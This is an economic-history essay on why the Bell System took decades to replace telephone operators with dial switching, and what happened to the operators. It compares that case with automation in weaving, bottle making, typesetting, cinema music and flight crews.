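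To separate size from other influences, Feigenbaum and Gross ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. They compared 2,991 cities, each with others in the same state, and tested whether three factors predicted that a city had converted any exchange by 1940: its adult population in 1910, the share of its young women who had jobs, and the share who were telephone operators. Only population did. By the coefficient they report, doubling a city's population raised its chance of conversion by about 9 percentage points (their text gives 12.5%), when the average chance was 11%. Among cities that converted between 1920 and 1940, those with twice the population did so about 14 months earlier.

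This is good evidence that big cities converted first, but it doesn't show why. Ordinary fixed costs, such as a new building or a team of installers, would produce the same order even if manual costs did not rise with the square of the number of subscribers. Bell's managers may also have given more attention to their largest markets. Population and state together account for only about a quarter of the variation in which cities converted.

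The data also stop in 1940, when nearly nine in ten of these cities had no automatic service, so the regression does not cover the longest part of the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross infer the later pattern from the earlier one. They found most of the conversion dates in digitised newspapers, which are scarcer for small towns. If they missed some small-town conversions, the estimated effect of city size is somewhat too large.

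### Monopoly and regulation

Monopoly does not explain the delay well, because Bell had strong competitors during the years when it ignored automatic switching. Mueller calculates that between 1902 and 1910, more than half of the exchanges in US cities with over 5,000 people had a rival exchange in the same city. The independent companies advertised their automatic service as cheaper and more private, but Bell still did not adopt it.

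According to Mueller, Bell and the independents refused to connect their networks, so a customer of one could not call a customer of the other. Each side competed mainly on how many people and places its subscribers could reach. This would have favoured spending on new lines over replacing working switchboards.

Competition might even have slowed conversion by splitting each town's subscribers between two companies. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a study which found that cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-saving kilns, because it was harder to recover the cost. AT&T was also not generally slow to innovate. Galambos (1992), in *Theodore N. Vail and the Role of Innovation in the Modern Bell System*, argues that Vail, who ran the company from 1907, reorganised it around long-term innovation and left behind managers who kept this up for decades. Nobody can observe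 a Bell System that faced competition throughout, and Feigenbaum and Gross admit that they cannot settle the question.

If anything, regulation should have sped up the spread of automatic switching. Under rate-of-return regulation, regulators set prices so that a company earned no more than a fair percentage on its capital. At 6%, for example, a company that bought $1 million of equipment could earn an extra $60,000 a year, but it made no profit on wages. Replacing operators with machines therefore raised the profit that regulators would allow.

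Newspaper reports support this. From Manhattan, Kansas, in 1924 to Tyler, Texas, in 1939, companies that introduced dial service asked for higher prices, often to cover its cost. These requests would be odd if dial service saved a lot of money. Either the savings in towns of that size were small, as the scale argument implies, or companies used conversion as an excuse to charge more.

### Depression, war and wages

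The Depression and the Second World War interrupted conversion but were too short to explain the almost sixty years between Bell's first conversion and its last. Few companies planned new conversions in the worst years of the Depression, when the number of telephones fell by about 6%, and the war stopped almost all installation. Yet the share of Bell telephones on dial nearly doubled during the 1930s. Subtracting a full ten years for the two events together would still leave almost fifty.

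Cheap labour is a stronger explanation for the delay. Price thinks the rise in wages during and after the First World War was probably the main reason Bell changed its mind, and AT&T complained in its own papers at the time about rising pay and a shortage of operators. In 1930 one of its managers wrote that, at the current rate of growth, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

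Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities and found that conversion to automatic switching was no more likely where more young women already had jobs. However, the telephone companies' own demand for operators did rise before conversion. In the decade before a city converted, the share of its young women who worked as operators grew by about a quarter.

This does not refute Price, because a national rise in wages reaches every city at about the same time and so would not show up in a comparison between cities. Size explains which cities Bell converted first. Wages may well explain why it started around 1919, but they do not explain why Santa Catalina was converted only in 1978.

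### Britain, Australia and the rest of Europe

Bell's monopoly and American regulation do not seem to explain the long delay, because Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones through the postal service, took even longer. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, 64 years later. Australia also began in 1912 and finished in 1991, after 79 years. Bell took 59 years from Norfolk to Santa Catalina.

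The three long transitions happened under different owners, so a purely American explanation is unlikely. But the date of the last manual exchange depends on a few remote places, so it is a poor guide to when most people got a dial. Bell was slow to provide dials to most of its customers. Purple Motes puts 26% of Bell telephones on automatic service in 1929. Its figures for other countries, taken from the historian Kenneth Lipartito, are 71% in Austria, 52% in the Netherlands, 40% in Germany and only 6% in Sweden, which had been an early leader in telephones. Some of these differences may come from how many of each country's telephones were in big cities, but the gap between 26% and 71% is large enough that managers' decisions may also have mattered.

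### Did Bell's managers wait too long?

Lipartito thinks that Bell could have saved money earlier. According to Purple Motes, he found that automatic switching would have cut Bell's yearly costs in large cities in 1910 by $5 to $8 a line, out of a total of $22. That is a saving of 23% to 36%, seven years before AT&T recommended the equipment. Purple Motes speculates that Bell's leaders may have come to believe automatic service was inferior after years of arguing so at public hearings, but there is no direct evidence for this. Price's explanation is that Bell's managers valued the flexibility of a human operator and doubted that a machine could match it.

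Lipartito and Feigenbaum and Gross largely agree about the technology. Lipartito also describes improvements that Strowger switches needed before Bell could use them, and the saving he gives for 1910 presumably depends on equipment that worked reliably in a large city, which AT&T's engineers did not think they had. It is harder to judge how much of the delay in the first thirty years was unavoidable, because a company that took the machine seriously in the 1890s might have solved these problems sooner.

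If Bell had acted on a saving of that size in 1910, conversion in the big cities could have begun up to nine years earlier. Acting then would have made little difference in the thousands of small towns where conversion did not yet pay.

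## Why was the change sudden in each town?

A telephone company typically spent two to three years preparing a town for dial service and a few minutes switching it over. The change was sudden because the new parts were of little use until all of them were in place, and because running two systems in one small exchange would have cost more than running either alone. Feigenbaum and Gross's small economic model explains fairly well why a company converted a town's local service all at once, but it would need changes to explain why operators went on handling long-distance calls for decades.

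### The cutover

Managers of Bell's regional companies chose when to convert each exchange, with only advice from AT&T's head office, so similar towns could change many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, but Lowell, a manufacturing town of similar size ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939.

After managers chose a town, they sought the regulator's approval and extended the exchange building or built a new one. Engineers installed the switching equipment and connected it to the rest of the network. The company assigned new telephone numbers, printed a new directory, delivered a dial telephone to every subscriber and taught people to use it.

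The company needed all its operators until the last evening and far fewer the next morning, so it filled some places with temporary operators in the months before the change. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so a company that stopped hiring permanent staff a year before the change could have lost a large part of its workforce without dismissing anyone.

The company announced the date of each cutover in advance and usually kept to it or was only slightly late. Most cutovers took place at midnight on a Saturday, when people made the fewest calls. Technicians cut the wires out of the switchboards and connected them to the automatic equipment, and a few minutes later subscribers could dial their own local calls. Midnight cutovers were so common that Feigenbaum and Gross used "midnight" as a search term to find cutovers in old newspapers.

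In a town with one exchange, converting gradually would have meant paying for the machines while still staffing a switchboard day and night, and passing many calls between the two. Street-by-street conversion was possible. A circular on telephone service from NIST, the US standards agency, lists equipment for combining manual and automatic switching, and large cities ran both for years, but smaller places rarely did. In AT&T's records, nearly all the converted cities with 50,000 to 100,000 people had every telephone on dial by 1940, however recently they had begun, which suggests that each city converted all at once.

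### Why converting one part might not pay

Feigenbaum and Gross's model describes a firm that makes its product through several activities. Each activity involves a task of its own, such as billing, and also depends on the integral task, which at AT&T was connecting calls. The firm can do each task by hand or by machine. The model has four quantities:

- n is the number of activities
- α (alpha) is the saving in an activity when machines do both its own task and the integral task, with half of the saving coming from each
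- β (beta) is the value of congruence, the saving in an activity when both tasks use the same method, whether by hand or by machine
- θ (theta) is the one-off cost of automating a task

Each activity costs 1 before any savings. An activity done entirely by hand costs 1 − β, because its two tasks already match. The firm has n activities, and Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of each rises in proportion to n, since a more complicated business is harder to run. The cost of each unit of output therefore includes a factor of n². The last two columns of the table show that cost in multiples of n² when β is 0.25.

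| What the firm automates | One-off cost | Cost per unit | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | (1 − β)n² | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Only the integral task | θ | (1 − α/2)n² | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Everything | (n + 1)θ | (1 − α − β)n² | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Automating only the integral task saves α/2 in every activity. But each activity's own task is still manual, so the two tasks no longer match and the firm loses β. If β is larger than α/2, the cost per unit rises, and the firm would lose money on the change even if the machine were free.

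With α at 0.4, the machine saves 0.20 but the mismatch adds 0.25, so the cost per unit rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Automating everything removes the mismatch and lowers the cost to 0.35. A manager who tried only the machine would conclude that it did not work, although the complete system would cut costs by more than half.

With α at 0.6, the machine saves 0.30, which more than covers the mismatch, so the cost falls to 0.70. The firm may still do better to convert everything at once. Suppose it has ten activities and its output stays the same. Automating the integral task saves 5 per unit of output and costs one θ. Automating everything saves 60 per unit and costs 11 θ, a saving of about 5.5 for each θ. So if the equipment is cheap enough for the single step to pay, converting everything pays better. With 20 activities, the single step saves 20 for one θ, but the other 20 steps save only 11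 each, so a firm might reasonably stop after the first.

Full automation can also be unprofitable. If θ is high compared with α, or the market is small, the firm stays fully manual until the machine improves or the market grows. Many parts of the business then change together, which is roughly what happened in each town.

These values of α and β are only illustrations. Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate either for AT&T, so they have no direct evidence that β exceeded α/2 at any date. The model also compares finished arrangements and does not include time. It can explain why a firm would not stay partly converted, but the change itself was fast because technicians can move wires in minutes.

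### The work that stayed manual

Taken literally, the model implies that a firm should automate nothing, only the integral task, or everything. Bell instead automated local calls and the activities closest to them, and left operators to handle long-distance, information and emergency calls, although Feigenbaum and Gross's diagram of AT&T's business links call switching to all of these. If every mismatch had been as costly as in the first example, this mixture should have looked unattractive.

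The likely explanation is that some links were stronger than others, whereas the model gives every activity the same α and β. An automatic exchange is useless to a subscriber whose telephone has no dial, so the exchange and the telephones had to change together. An operator with a suitable switchboard could still put a long-distance call through to a dial telephone, so a mismatch there did little harm. Also, no machine of the 1920s could have handled an entire long-distance call.

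The model can accommodate this with a small change. Suppose that machines can take over only a share s of the activities along with the integral task. The cost per unit is then:

(1 − α/2 − s(α/2 + β))n²

With β at 0.25 and α at 0.4, this cost falls below the manual cost of 0.75 once s passes one-ninth. If half the activities convert, the cost is 0.575. The company therefore has to automate a large enough group of connected activities at the same time, though not all of them. That fits a cutover, in which dials, numbers, directories and local switching changed together and long-distance service changed later.

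The revised version fits the record better but is harder to disprove, because anyone can describe whatever stayed manual as weakly linked. The large cities provide a partial check. They had automatic and manual exchanges side by side for years, so a mismatch between exchanges was evidently tolerable, and the need for everything to match was strongest within a single exchange.

Another possible obstacle is that operators' jobs combined switching with other tasks, such as monitoring calls and writing billing tickets. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, because companies passed those tasks to other workers after a cutover. Their argument fits local calls better than long-distance ones, where operators were still needed to write tickets until Bell had equipment to do it.

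### Jobs at the exchange

To measure the loss of operators' jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross again compared census records from converted and unconverted cities. They reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages, added a list from AT&T's archives, and found 688 US cities that had converted at least one exchange before the census of April 1940. Most of the analysis covers about 2,850 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had converted before the 1940 census. It adjusts for differences in how large and small cities were already developing.

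Feigenbaum and Gross's main results concern white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mostly recruited; it hired no Black operators until after 1940. The number of women in this group working as operators was growing moderately before a cutover, then fell by 50 to 80% and stayed low. Although the census was taken only every ten years, Feigenbaum and Gross could date the fall because some cities had converted one year before a census and others five or nine years before. By comparing these cities, they found that the full drop came within the first two years. The drop removed nearly 2% of all the jobs that young women held in the town.

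The loss across all ages was smaller. Feigenbaum and Gross describe it as nearly 50% of operators and 30% of all telephone workers, but their estimates are in logarithms and convert to about 36% and 23%. The range of 50 to 80% for young women comes from a chart that also uses logarithms, and if they read it the same way, the true range is about 40 to 55%. However, they probably missed some cutovers and counted those towns as unconverted, which would understate the effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that dial service cut the need for operators by two-thirds. It surveyed only 18 exchanges, but it measured the change at the exchange itself.

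The remaining operators were about a year and a half older on average, and the share over 25 rose by 6 percentage points. This may be because the remaining calls were harder, or because companies reduced their staff by hiring fewer beginners. Young, white, American-born women fell from 69% of operators in the telephone industry in 1920 to 28% in 1940, while the share of operators who were married rose from 12% to 40%.

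Conversion also created work, but little of it went to the women who had lost their jobs. Besides the extra clerks, managers and electrical engineers, converted towns had about 7% more mechanics, but all of these groups were small compared with the operators. Most of the technicians who maintained the new equipment were men, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no increase in young women doing other jobs in the telephone industry. The number of workers per manager, which averaged 22 across all cities, fell by about 13.

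### What happened to the operators

To learn what became of individual operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in two censuses ten years apart, which is difficult because most women changed their surnames when they married. They used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their relatives' pages, and found 27,473 operators, about one in six of those they were looking for. They weighted the results to make the group more representative. They compared these women with operators in unconverted cities and with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

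An operator whose town had converted was about 8 percentage points less likely to still be an operator ten years later. The effect was modest for such an abrupt change because most operators would have left within ten years anyway, but the cutover removed about a third of those who would otherwise have stayed.

Women over 25 lost the most. A decade later, they were 12 to 14 percentage points less likely to be operators and about 7 points less likely to have any job. Companies had kept a larger share of their older operators, but the older women they dismissed were more likely to have been planning a career there. The effect on whether younger women had any job was smaller and less certain.

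Operators who still had jobs after a cutover tended to have worse ones. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the typical pay in their new occupations was about 5% lower than it would have been without the cutover. These operators were also about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation.

ETHW reports that many displaced operators went to run switchboards in office buildings. Linked census records give little support for this, since the probability of working as an operator in another industry rose by less than half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. Some women did make the move. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 report in which the US Women's Bureau followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some of them in other cities, and 33 had jobs elsewhere, including 10 in shops, 8 in clerical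 work and 7 on private switchboards. The other 27, about a third, had no recorded job. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and then earned less. Telephone companies asked local businesses to help find work for displaced operators.

### Women who reached working age later

Automating this entry-level job could have harmed many more people than held it at the time, because operators came and went quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about one in seven white, American-born women born around 1900 had worked as operators at some point. After a town's cutover, girls leaving school there mostly lost this option.

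Census data show no detectable fall in young women's overall employment after a cutover. The share working as operators dropped by 0.66 percentage points, but the share working in any job rose by 0.04 points. The second estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so a fall in overall employment as large as the drop in operator jobs is unlikely but not ruled out.

The growth of other occupations makes a full recovery more plausible. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurants rose by 0.8 and the share working as typists or secretaries by 0.5. Those aged 16 to 20 moved mostly into restaurant work, which paid less than operator jobs. Secretarial jobs paid about the same as operator jobs, and most of their growth came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Newspaper advertisements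 for typists and waitresses increased by about 20% after cutovers.

Dial service could not have created this demand. AT&T estimated that it saved 2.4 seconds a call, which Feigenbaum and Gross calculate came to less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. They think employers found new uses for the young women the telephone companies no longer hired, and that the years of public preparation may have let some girls change their plans in time.

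The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities, where most jobs went to men, and young women's employment did fall after cutovers in the cities the Depression hit hardest.

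## Do other skilled trades show the same pattern?

Machines took over other skilled trades at very different speeds. Sound film replaced the orchestras in American cinemas within about four years. Weavers lost one task after another to machines over a century, yet there were more weavers at the end than at the start. The table compares these two trades with glass bottle making, typesetting and flying airliners. Its dates refer to the simplest version of each product, because machines could weave coarse cloth and set plain text long before they could handle fine cloth and advertisements. Typesetting has two rows because computers arrived about seventy years after the Linotype, the first successful typesetting machine.

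| Trade | Machine matched people | First serious use | Years until nearly universal | Order in which tasks went | What stayed human | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving | early 1800s | 1814 (US) | about 40 | the loom's motions, then adjusting and stopping it, then changing shuttles | mending breaks, watching the looms | grew for a century, later collapsed |
| Glass bottles | 1890s for jars, 1905 for bottles | 1893 and 1905 | about 20 from 1905 | shaping jars, shaping bottles, gathering the glass | special orders, tending machines | skilled jobs grew until 1905, then fell by over two-thirds by 1924 |
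| Typesetting (Linotype) | about 1887 | about 1890 | about 15, in city newspapers | setting plain text | reading copy, keying, advertisements | fell in 1894–96, recovered by about 1900 |
| Typesetting (computers) | 1960s | 1960s | about 25 | breaking lines, keying, making up pages | design | typesetters almost vanished, designers increased |
| Cinema music | 1926 | 1926–27 | about 4 | all live playing at once | recording the soundtrack | about 22,000 US jobs lost |
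| Flight crews | 1940s to 1960s, by role | 1940s to 1960s | about 15 to 40, by role | radio, navigation, engine management | two pilots | three roles went, pilots increased |

### Weaving

A weaver crosses two sets of threads. She raises some of the lengthwise threads, sends a shuttle carrying yarn through the gap, presses the new thread against the finished cloth and then raises a different set. The first power looms took over all of these motions at once, as well as letting out the thread and winding up the cloth. Someone who listed the weaver's tasks by her hand movements would have concluded that the machine had automated weaving.

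But the looms kept stopping because bobbins ran out of yarn, threads broke or shuttles flew out, and each stopped loom stayed idle until somebody fixed the problem. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) models cotton weaving around these stoppages. In the simplest version, if a loom runs for five minutes on one bobbin and the weaver needs one minute to replace it, she can tend six looms in rotation, and a seventh would add no output. A bobbin that lasts ten minutes raises the limit to 11 looms. Random thread breaks lower it, because two looms sometimes stop at once.

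Inventors spent the rest of the century reducing the stoppages. A device that kept the edges of the cloth from pulling in was in use by 1825, and another that adjusted the tension of the threads by 1835. The weft fork, which stopped the loom when the yarn ran out, dates from the 1830s, but American mills did not use it widely until the 1870s. Weavers went on changing shuttles by hand until the Northrop loom of 1895. Four years later, Northrop looms still made up only about 6.5% of the looms in use, and many of those were on trial. Fully automating this one task took more than eighty years from the first American power looms.

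By 1902 a weaver produced over 25 times as much cloth an hour as a weaver a century earlier, and tended seven or eight looms instead of one. Bessen calculates that inventions alone would have roughly doubled the number of looms per weaver, but the number rose sevenfold. Much of the difference came from practice, since a new weaver might keep a loom running only 20% of the time. The published version of the study, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012), attributes most of the apparent shift towards labour-saving methods to better workers, who spent less time watching each loom.

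Hand weaving also survived for decades. Britain still had many hand weavers in the 1830s, working at home for falling pay, but most had gone by the 1850s.

### Glass bottles

Bottle making is a useful comparison because its workers first got a machine that helped them and then, within a few years, one that replaced them. Barnett's *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926) reconstructs both episodes from union records and factory data.

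Glass blowers worked in teams of seven. Two men blew the glass into moulds, a third shaped the neck, and four boys opened the moulds, carried bottles and cleaned the pipes. The semi-automatic machines of the 1890s pressed and blew the glass, but one worker still gathered it from the furnace and another worked the levers. These two could make 4,300 quart jars a day, while three hand blowers made 3,600.

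By 1905, 250 of these machines were doing work that would have needed about 1,500 hand blowers, a quarter of the trade in 1897. Almost nobody had to leave the trade, because the machines could make only wide-mouthed jars and bottles, and total bottle production grew by nearly half between 1899 and 1904. Most jar blowers moved to other kinds of bottle, and the number of hand blowers rose from 6,000 to 9,000.

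The Owens bottle machine, which came into use in 1905, sucked glass from the furnace and needed only a supervisor. Its makers put the labour cost of a gross of pint beer bottles at 10 cents, against $1.47 by hand. Even so, automatic machines took 12 years to reach half of the country's bottle production. They made 80% in 1922–23 and 90% in 1924–25.

Barnett gives several reasons for the delay despite a 93% saving in labour cost. The Owens company licensed the machine to selected manufacturers, each for particular kinds of bottle, so factories elsewhere could survive by being closer to their customers. Many customers also wanted small batches in a distinctive shape, which suited hand work. The semi-automatic machines kept improving, and by 1917 nearly all of them needed only one operator. The Owens machine also had to be adapted to each type of bottle, and it did not make small medicine bottles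 well until about 1915.

Growth in bottle production hid much of the effect. In 1917 about 4,000 workers without automatic machines made about as many bottles as the whole industry had made with 10,000 workers in 1905, because half of the 4,000 now used improved semi-automatic machines. By 1924 fewer than 3,000 skilled and semi-skilled workers made 18 million gross of bottles, compared with 12 million gross in 1905. The industry had also employed at least 8,000 unskilled helpers, mostly boys, and nine-tenths of these jobs were gone.

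After 1917 the Owens machine competed with a feeder that dropped measured lumps of molten glass into simpler machines. According to *Making Glass Bottles*, Michael Owens turned down the rights to the feeder soon after its invention, although he had once been a glass blower. His company began using it under licence in 1920, and improved versions later supplied the great majority of bottle machines.

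### Typesetting

In 1887 printers still set type as they had four centuries earlier, picking metal letters one by one out of a case. With the Linotype, an operator pressed keys and the machine cast each line of text as a single piece of metal. A hand compositor averaged at most 1,000 ems an hour (an em is a unit for measuring type), while a Linotype operator reached 4,000 to 6,000.

Barnett estimated that this could have displaced 36,000 printers. About 7,500 machines were running at the start of 1904, each doing the work of four compositors, which gives 30,000. He raised the total to 45,000 because many machines ran for more than one shift, then lowered it to account for a shorter working day.

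The actual loss was much smaller. In 15 New York printing offices, 293 machines reduced the number of printers from 1,512 to 968, or fewer than two lost jobs per machine. Some of the former compositors now operated the machines, and cheaper typesetting immediately led to more of it. Newspapers stopped buying ready-made plates of filler text, which they had used to save on typesetting, and editors became more willing to throw out text already set. Later the newspapers grew larger. By about 1900, printers and publishers generally believed that the newspapers that had mechanised around 1895 employed as many printers as before.

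The years 1894 to 1896 were still hard for printers, because the Linotype was being installed fastest during an economic depression. Most of those who could not find work were older men who had specialised in plain text and could not learn the machine quickly enough. Some moved to small towns that had no Linotype yet, and others left the trade.

Computers did far more damage to the occupation. From the 1960s they calculated line breaks and drove machines that set type photographically. Journalists then began typing their articles straight into the system, so printers no longer had to key them again. The New York Times produced its last edition with Linotypes in July 1978. Typesetters still composed pages from designers' drawings, and designers marked corrections on the results. According to Bessen, desktop publishing in the 1980s let designers compose the pages themselves. The number of typesetters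 fell as the number of graphic designers grew.

### Cinemas and cockpits

Silent films needed live music, played by a single pianist in a small town or a full orchestra in a city. Warner Bros. released a feature film with a recorded score in August 1926 and *The Jazz Singer*, with some recorded singing and speech, in October 1927. By 1930 the Hollywood studios had practically stopped making silent films, and by the early 1930s nearly every American cinema still in business had sound. According to a commonly quoted figure, 22,000 cinema musicians had lost their jobs by 1930. Recording soundtracks gave regular work to only a few hundred.

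The Depression would have caused some of this loss anyway, because it closed cinemas and cut their spending on stage shows. But it can't explain why musicians disappeared from cinemas that stayed open.

The change was fast because of how films reached the public. A telephone company could leave a small town on manual service for decades because its operators could still connect calls to the rest of the country, but a cinema without sound equipment soon had no new films to show. One recording also served every cinema, so playing it in more places did not raise the cost of the music. This was the closest any of the five trades came to a national cutover.

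Airlines reduced cockpit crews over about half a century. In the 1940s, a long ocean flight could carry two pilots, a radio operator who sent messages in Morse code, a navigator, and a flight engineer who managed the engines and other systems. Better voice radio made the radio operator unnecessary, and the job had gone from most long routes by about 1960. Radar-based instruments began replacing navigators in the 1960s. The Boeing 747 entered service in 1970 without a navigator, using inertial navigation, which works out the aircraft's position from its own movements.

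Flight engineers lasted longest. The Douglas DC-9 flew with two pilots and no engineer from 1965, but larger airliners kept the engineer until the 1980s, and some older aircraft flew with one into the 2000s. Pilots still flew the aircraft in unusual conditions, decided whether to divert, talked to air traffic control and checked the automatic systems. The number of pilots rose because air travel grew enormously.

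### Why some trades grew

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, attributes the growth in weaving jobs to demand for cheaper cloth. If each worker makes A yards of cloth and people buy D yards, the industry needs L = D/A workers. When A doubles, competition should roughly halve the price of cloth. Jobs increase if people then buy more than twice as much, and decrease if they buy less than that.

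The result can be written with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%:

change in jobs ≈ (ε − 1) × change in productivity

A 10% gain in productivity raises employment by about 5% if ε is 1.5 and lowers it by about 5% if ε is 0.5. In the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. A larger and richer population accounts for some of the extra demand, so these totals do not measure ε directly.

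Elasticity can also fall as a product gets cheaper. When cloth is expensive, many people have too few clothes and buy more as the price falls. Once they have enough, they use extra cloth for curtains and other less valuable purposes, and eventually a lower price hardly changes what they buy. Bessen shows that demand follows this pattern under several common assumptions about how people value a product, so employment first rises and then falls as productivity grows. American makers of this kind of cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused part of the later decline.

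Weaving jobs increased, but Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that the real wages of British cotton weavers did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of the country's largest industries.

In other trades, the effect of machines on jobs depended heavily on demand for the product. Barnett thought demand for bottles responded very little to their price, since a bottle is a small part of the cost of what it contains. The growth in demand that protected bottle blowers before 1905 came from people drinking more bottled beer and preferring food in glass for hygiene. In stonecutting, planing machines helped lower the price of Bedford limestone in Chicago from $1.85 a cubic foot in the late 1880s to about $1.12 in 1913. But concrete and terra cotta were taking over the market, and the country probably produced less exterior building stone (apart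 from granite) in 1915 than in 1900. Barnett estimates that half of the stonecutters had left the trade by 1915.

Demand made no difference for the cinema musicians, because a cinema with a soundtrack needed no musicians however many tickets it sold. The formula works only while each unit of output still needs some labour.

The share of a job's tasks that a machine takes over therefore matters as well. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) separates a job's average exposure, meaning how closely new technology matches its tasks overall, from how concentrated that exposure is in a few of the tasks. Suppose two jobs each consist of four equal tasks. A machine takes over a quarter of every task in the first job and one whole task in the second. Average exposure is 25% in both, but workers in the second job can move their time to the three tasks that the machine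 does not do.

To test this, Liu and colleagues had a language model describe the tasks in each census occupation for every decade from 1850 to 2010, then compared the descriptions with the text of patents. Occupations with higher average exposure grew more slowly afterwards. Among occupations with the same average, those with more concentrated exposure did better. The telephone operator is their example of broad exposure.

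This fits the five trades fairly well. Sound film replaced everything a cinema musician did at work. The power loom took over the motions of weaving, but weavers still had to deal with stoppages, and the Linotype still required a printer's knowledge of spelling, spacing and copy. In the cockpit, how much of a job the machine took over depended on how airlines had divided the work. A better navigation system did only part of the work of a five-person crew, but it did the navigator's whole job.

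Liu and colleagues found the pattern in every period they studied except 1880 to 1920, which includes the years of the Linotype and the first Owens machines. They attribute the exception to changes in how the census defined occupations. They may be right, but the data still do not confirm the explanation for these two cases, which it seems to fit.

Two of their other results match the history of typesetting. Technology that affected cognitive tasks was associated with rising employment before the computer era and falling employment after the 1960s, much as printers recovered from the Linotype but not from computers. Average exposure also hurt older workers more than younger ones, similar to the experience of compositors who could not adapt in the 1890s.

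### What unions could change

Most of these trades had strong unions, which tried nearly every response to new machines. In 1888, when North America had fewer than 100 Linotypes, the International Typographical Union decided to accept the machine provided that union printers operated it. Some large local branches bought or rented machines so their members could practise. The union also restricted apprentices' use of the Linotype to keep the new jobs for displaced compositors.

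The policy seems to have worked. By 1904 more than 90% of the operators in the union's returns were members, and most of them worked eight hours a day, compared with the ten that hand compositors had worked. Hourly pay in the ten largest cities was about 20% above the 1891 rate for hand work. Samuel Gompers, who led the American Federation of Labor, credited the union's strength.

Barnett disagreed. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up, and even non-union offices nearly always hired printers. The union had won a rule that suited employers, because a trained printer got the most out of the machine. The union had probably also made the Linotype spread faster by training its members.

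Unions had much less success when they tried to offset a machine's cost advantage. In 1891 the flint glass workers' union limited how many jars a worker could make on an early semi-automatic machine, so that the labour cost per jar would match that of handwork. The patent owner stopped using the machine in his own factory and licensed it to non-union competitors. The glass bottle blowers later accepted lower pay to compete with the Owens machine, including cuts of 20% on many kinds of bottle in 1909 and again in 1912. Barnett found that the cuts did not noticeably prevent displacement.

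The blowers' limits on apprentices may have done more good. In some years the blowers persuaded manufacturers to take no apprentices, and from 1913 apprentices earned 75% of a qualified blower's rate instead of 50%, so employers had little reason to train more than they needed. Fewer young men entered a trade that was about to shrink.

Workers could stop a machine for a while in one place by refusing to work with it. Chicago's stonecutters shut down every stone planer in the city from June 1899 until after the building strike of 1900, leaving more than $100,000 of machinery idle. But quarries in Indiana could plane the stone before shipping it, so the union also had to try to keep that stone out of the city. The musicians' union could not win even a temporary local halt to the use of recorded sound in cinemas. It paid for newspaper advertisements against "canned music", but cinemas kept installing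 sound equipment.

Airline crews delayed automation for longer. In the United States, a 1948 rule required a flight engineer on all large airliners, and pilots and engineers fought for years over who should fill the third seat. Even after the rule changed in 1965, the pilots' union insisted on a third crew member in the Boeing 737 at some airlines, including United. The practice ended only in the early 1980s, after a presidential commission found that two pilots were enough for the new generation of airliners. Unlike the stonecutters, the cockpit unions did not have to compete with non-union workshops that used machines. They could also make safety arguments, on which regulators had to take a position.

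At New York's newspapers, automation arrived well before most of the printers left. In 1974 the printers agreed to let publishers automate freely in return for guaranteed lifetime employment for about 1,800 of them. The machines arrived within a few years, but employment fell mainly as printers retired or accepted payments to leave. A forecaster who looked only at the number of printers employed would have dated the automation far too late.

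### What a count of occupations hides

If most machines took over only part of a job, few occupations should have disappeared. Bessen's census count supports this, as automation eliminated only the elevator operator. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that, in the same count, 32 occupations disappeared because demand fell, five disappeared because their technology became obsolete, and about six in seven survived.

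The count is good evidence that automation rarely removes every task in a job, but much weaker evidence that automation does little harm to workers. An occupation counts as surviving even if nearly everyone leaves it, as the telephone operators did. Because the count begins in 1950, it also misses the hand weavers and most of the hand glass blowers.

Broad census categories hide other losses. The 1950 census grouped navigators with pilots, and cinema pianists with music teachers. Both categories still exist in some form, so the count does not include the disappearance of navigators or cinema pianists.

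The line between automation and obsolescence is also debatable. Bessen classes telegraph operators as obsolete, which is reasonable for a study of machines taking over tasks. But in the ordinary sense they still lost their jobs to a machine, and a reader worried about unemployment might want to count the five obsolete occupations together with the one that was automated.

In a 2022 article, the Bureau of Labor Statistics warned that broad job titles can also exaggerate the threat from automation. Some estimates of the jobs at risk from self-driving trucks included about 3 million drivers, but only 1.7 million of them drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers on local trips. The Bureau examined occupations that writers on automation often cite as examples and found little sign that job losses in them were speeding up. Its employment data end before the current generation of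 language models, so they don't reflect those models' effects.

Counting old occupations also leaves out new work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2021) matched eight decades of new job titles to census records and estimated that most Americans now work in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. *Most work is new work, US census data shows* (MIT News) attributes new jobs to changing tastes as well as technology, and reports that tattooing became a census job category in 1950 and hypnotherapy in 1980.

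New jobs often go to people other than those who lost the old ones. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that younger and more educated workers do a disproportionate share of new work. An older compositor who lost his job in 1895 would probably have gained little from the new occupations.

### The cases that historians can study

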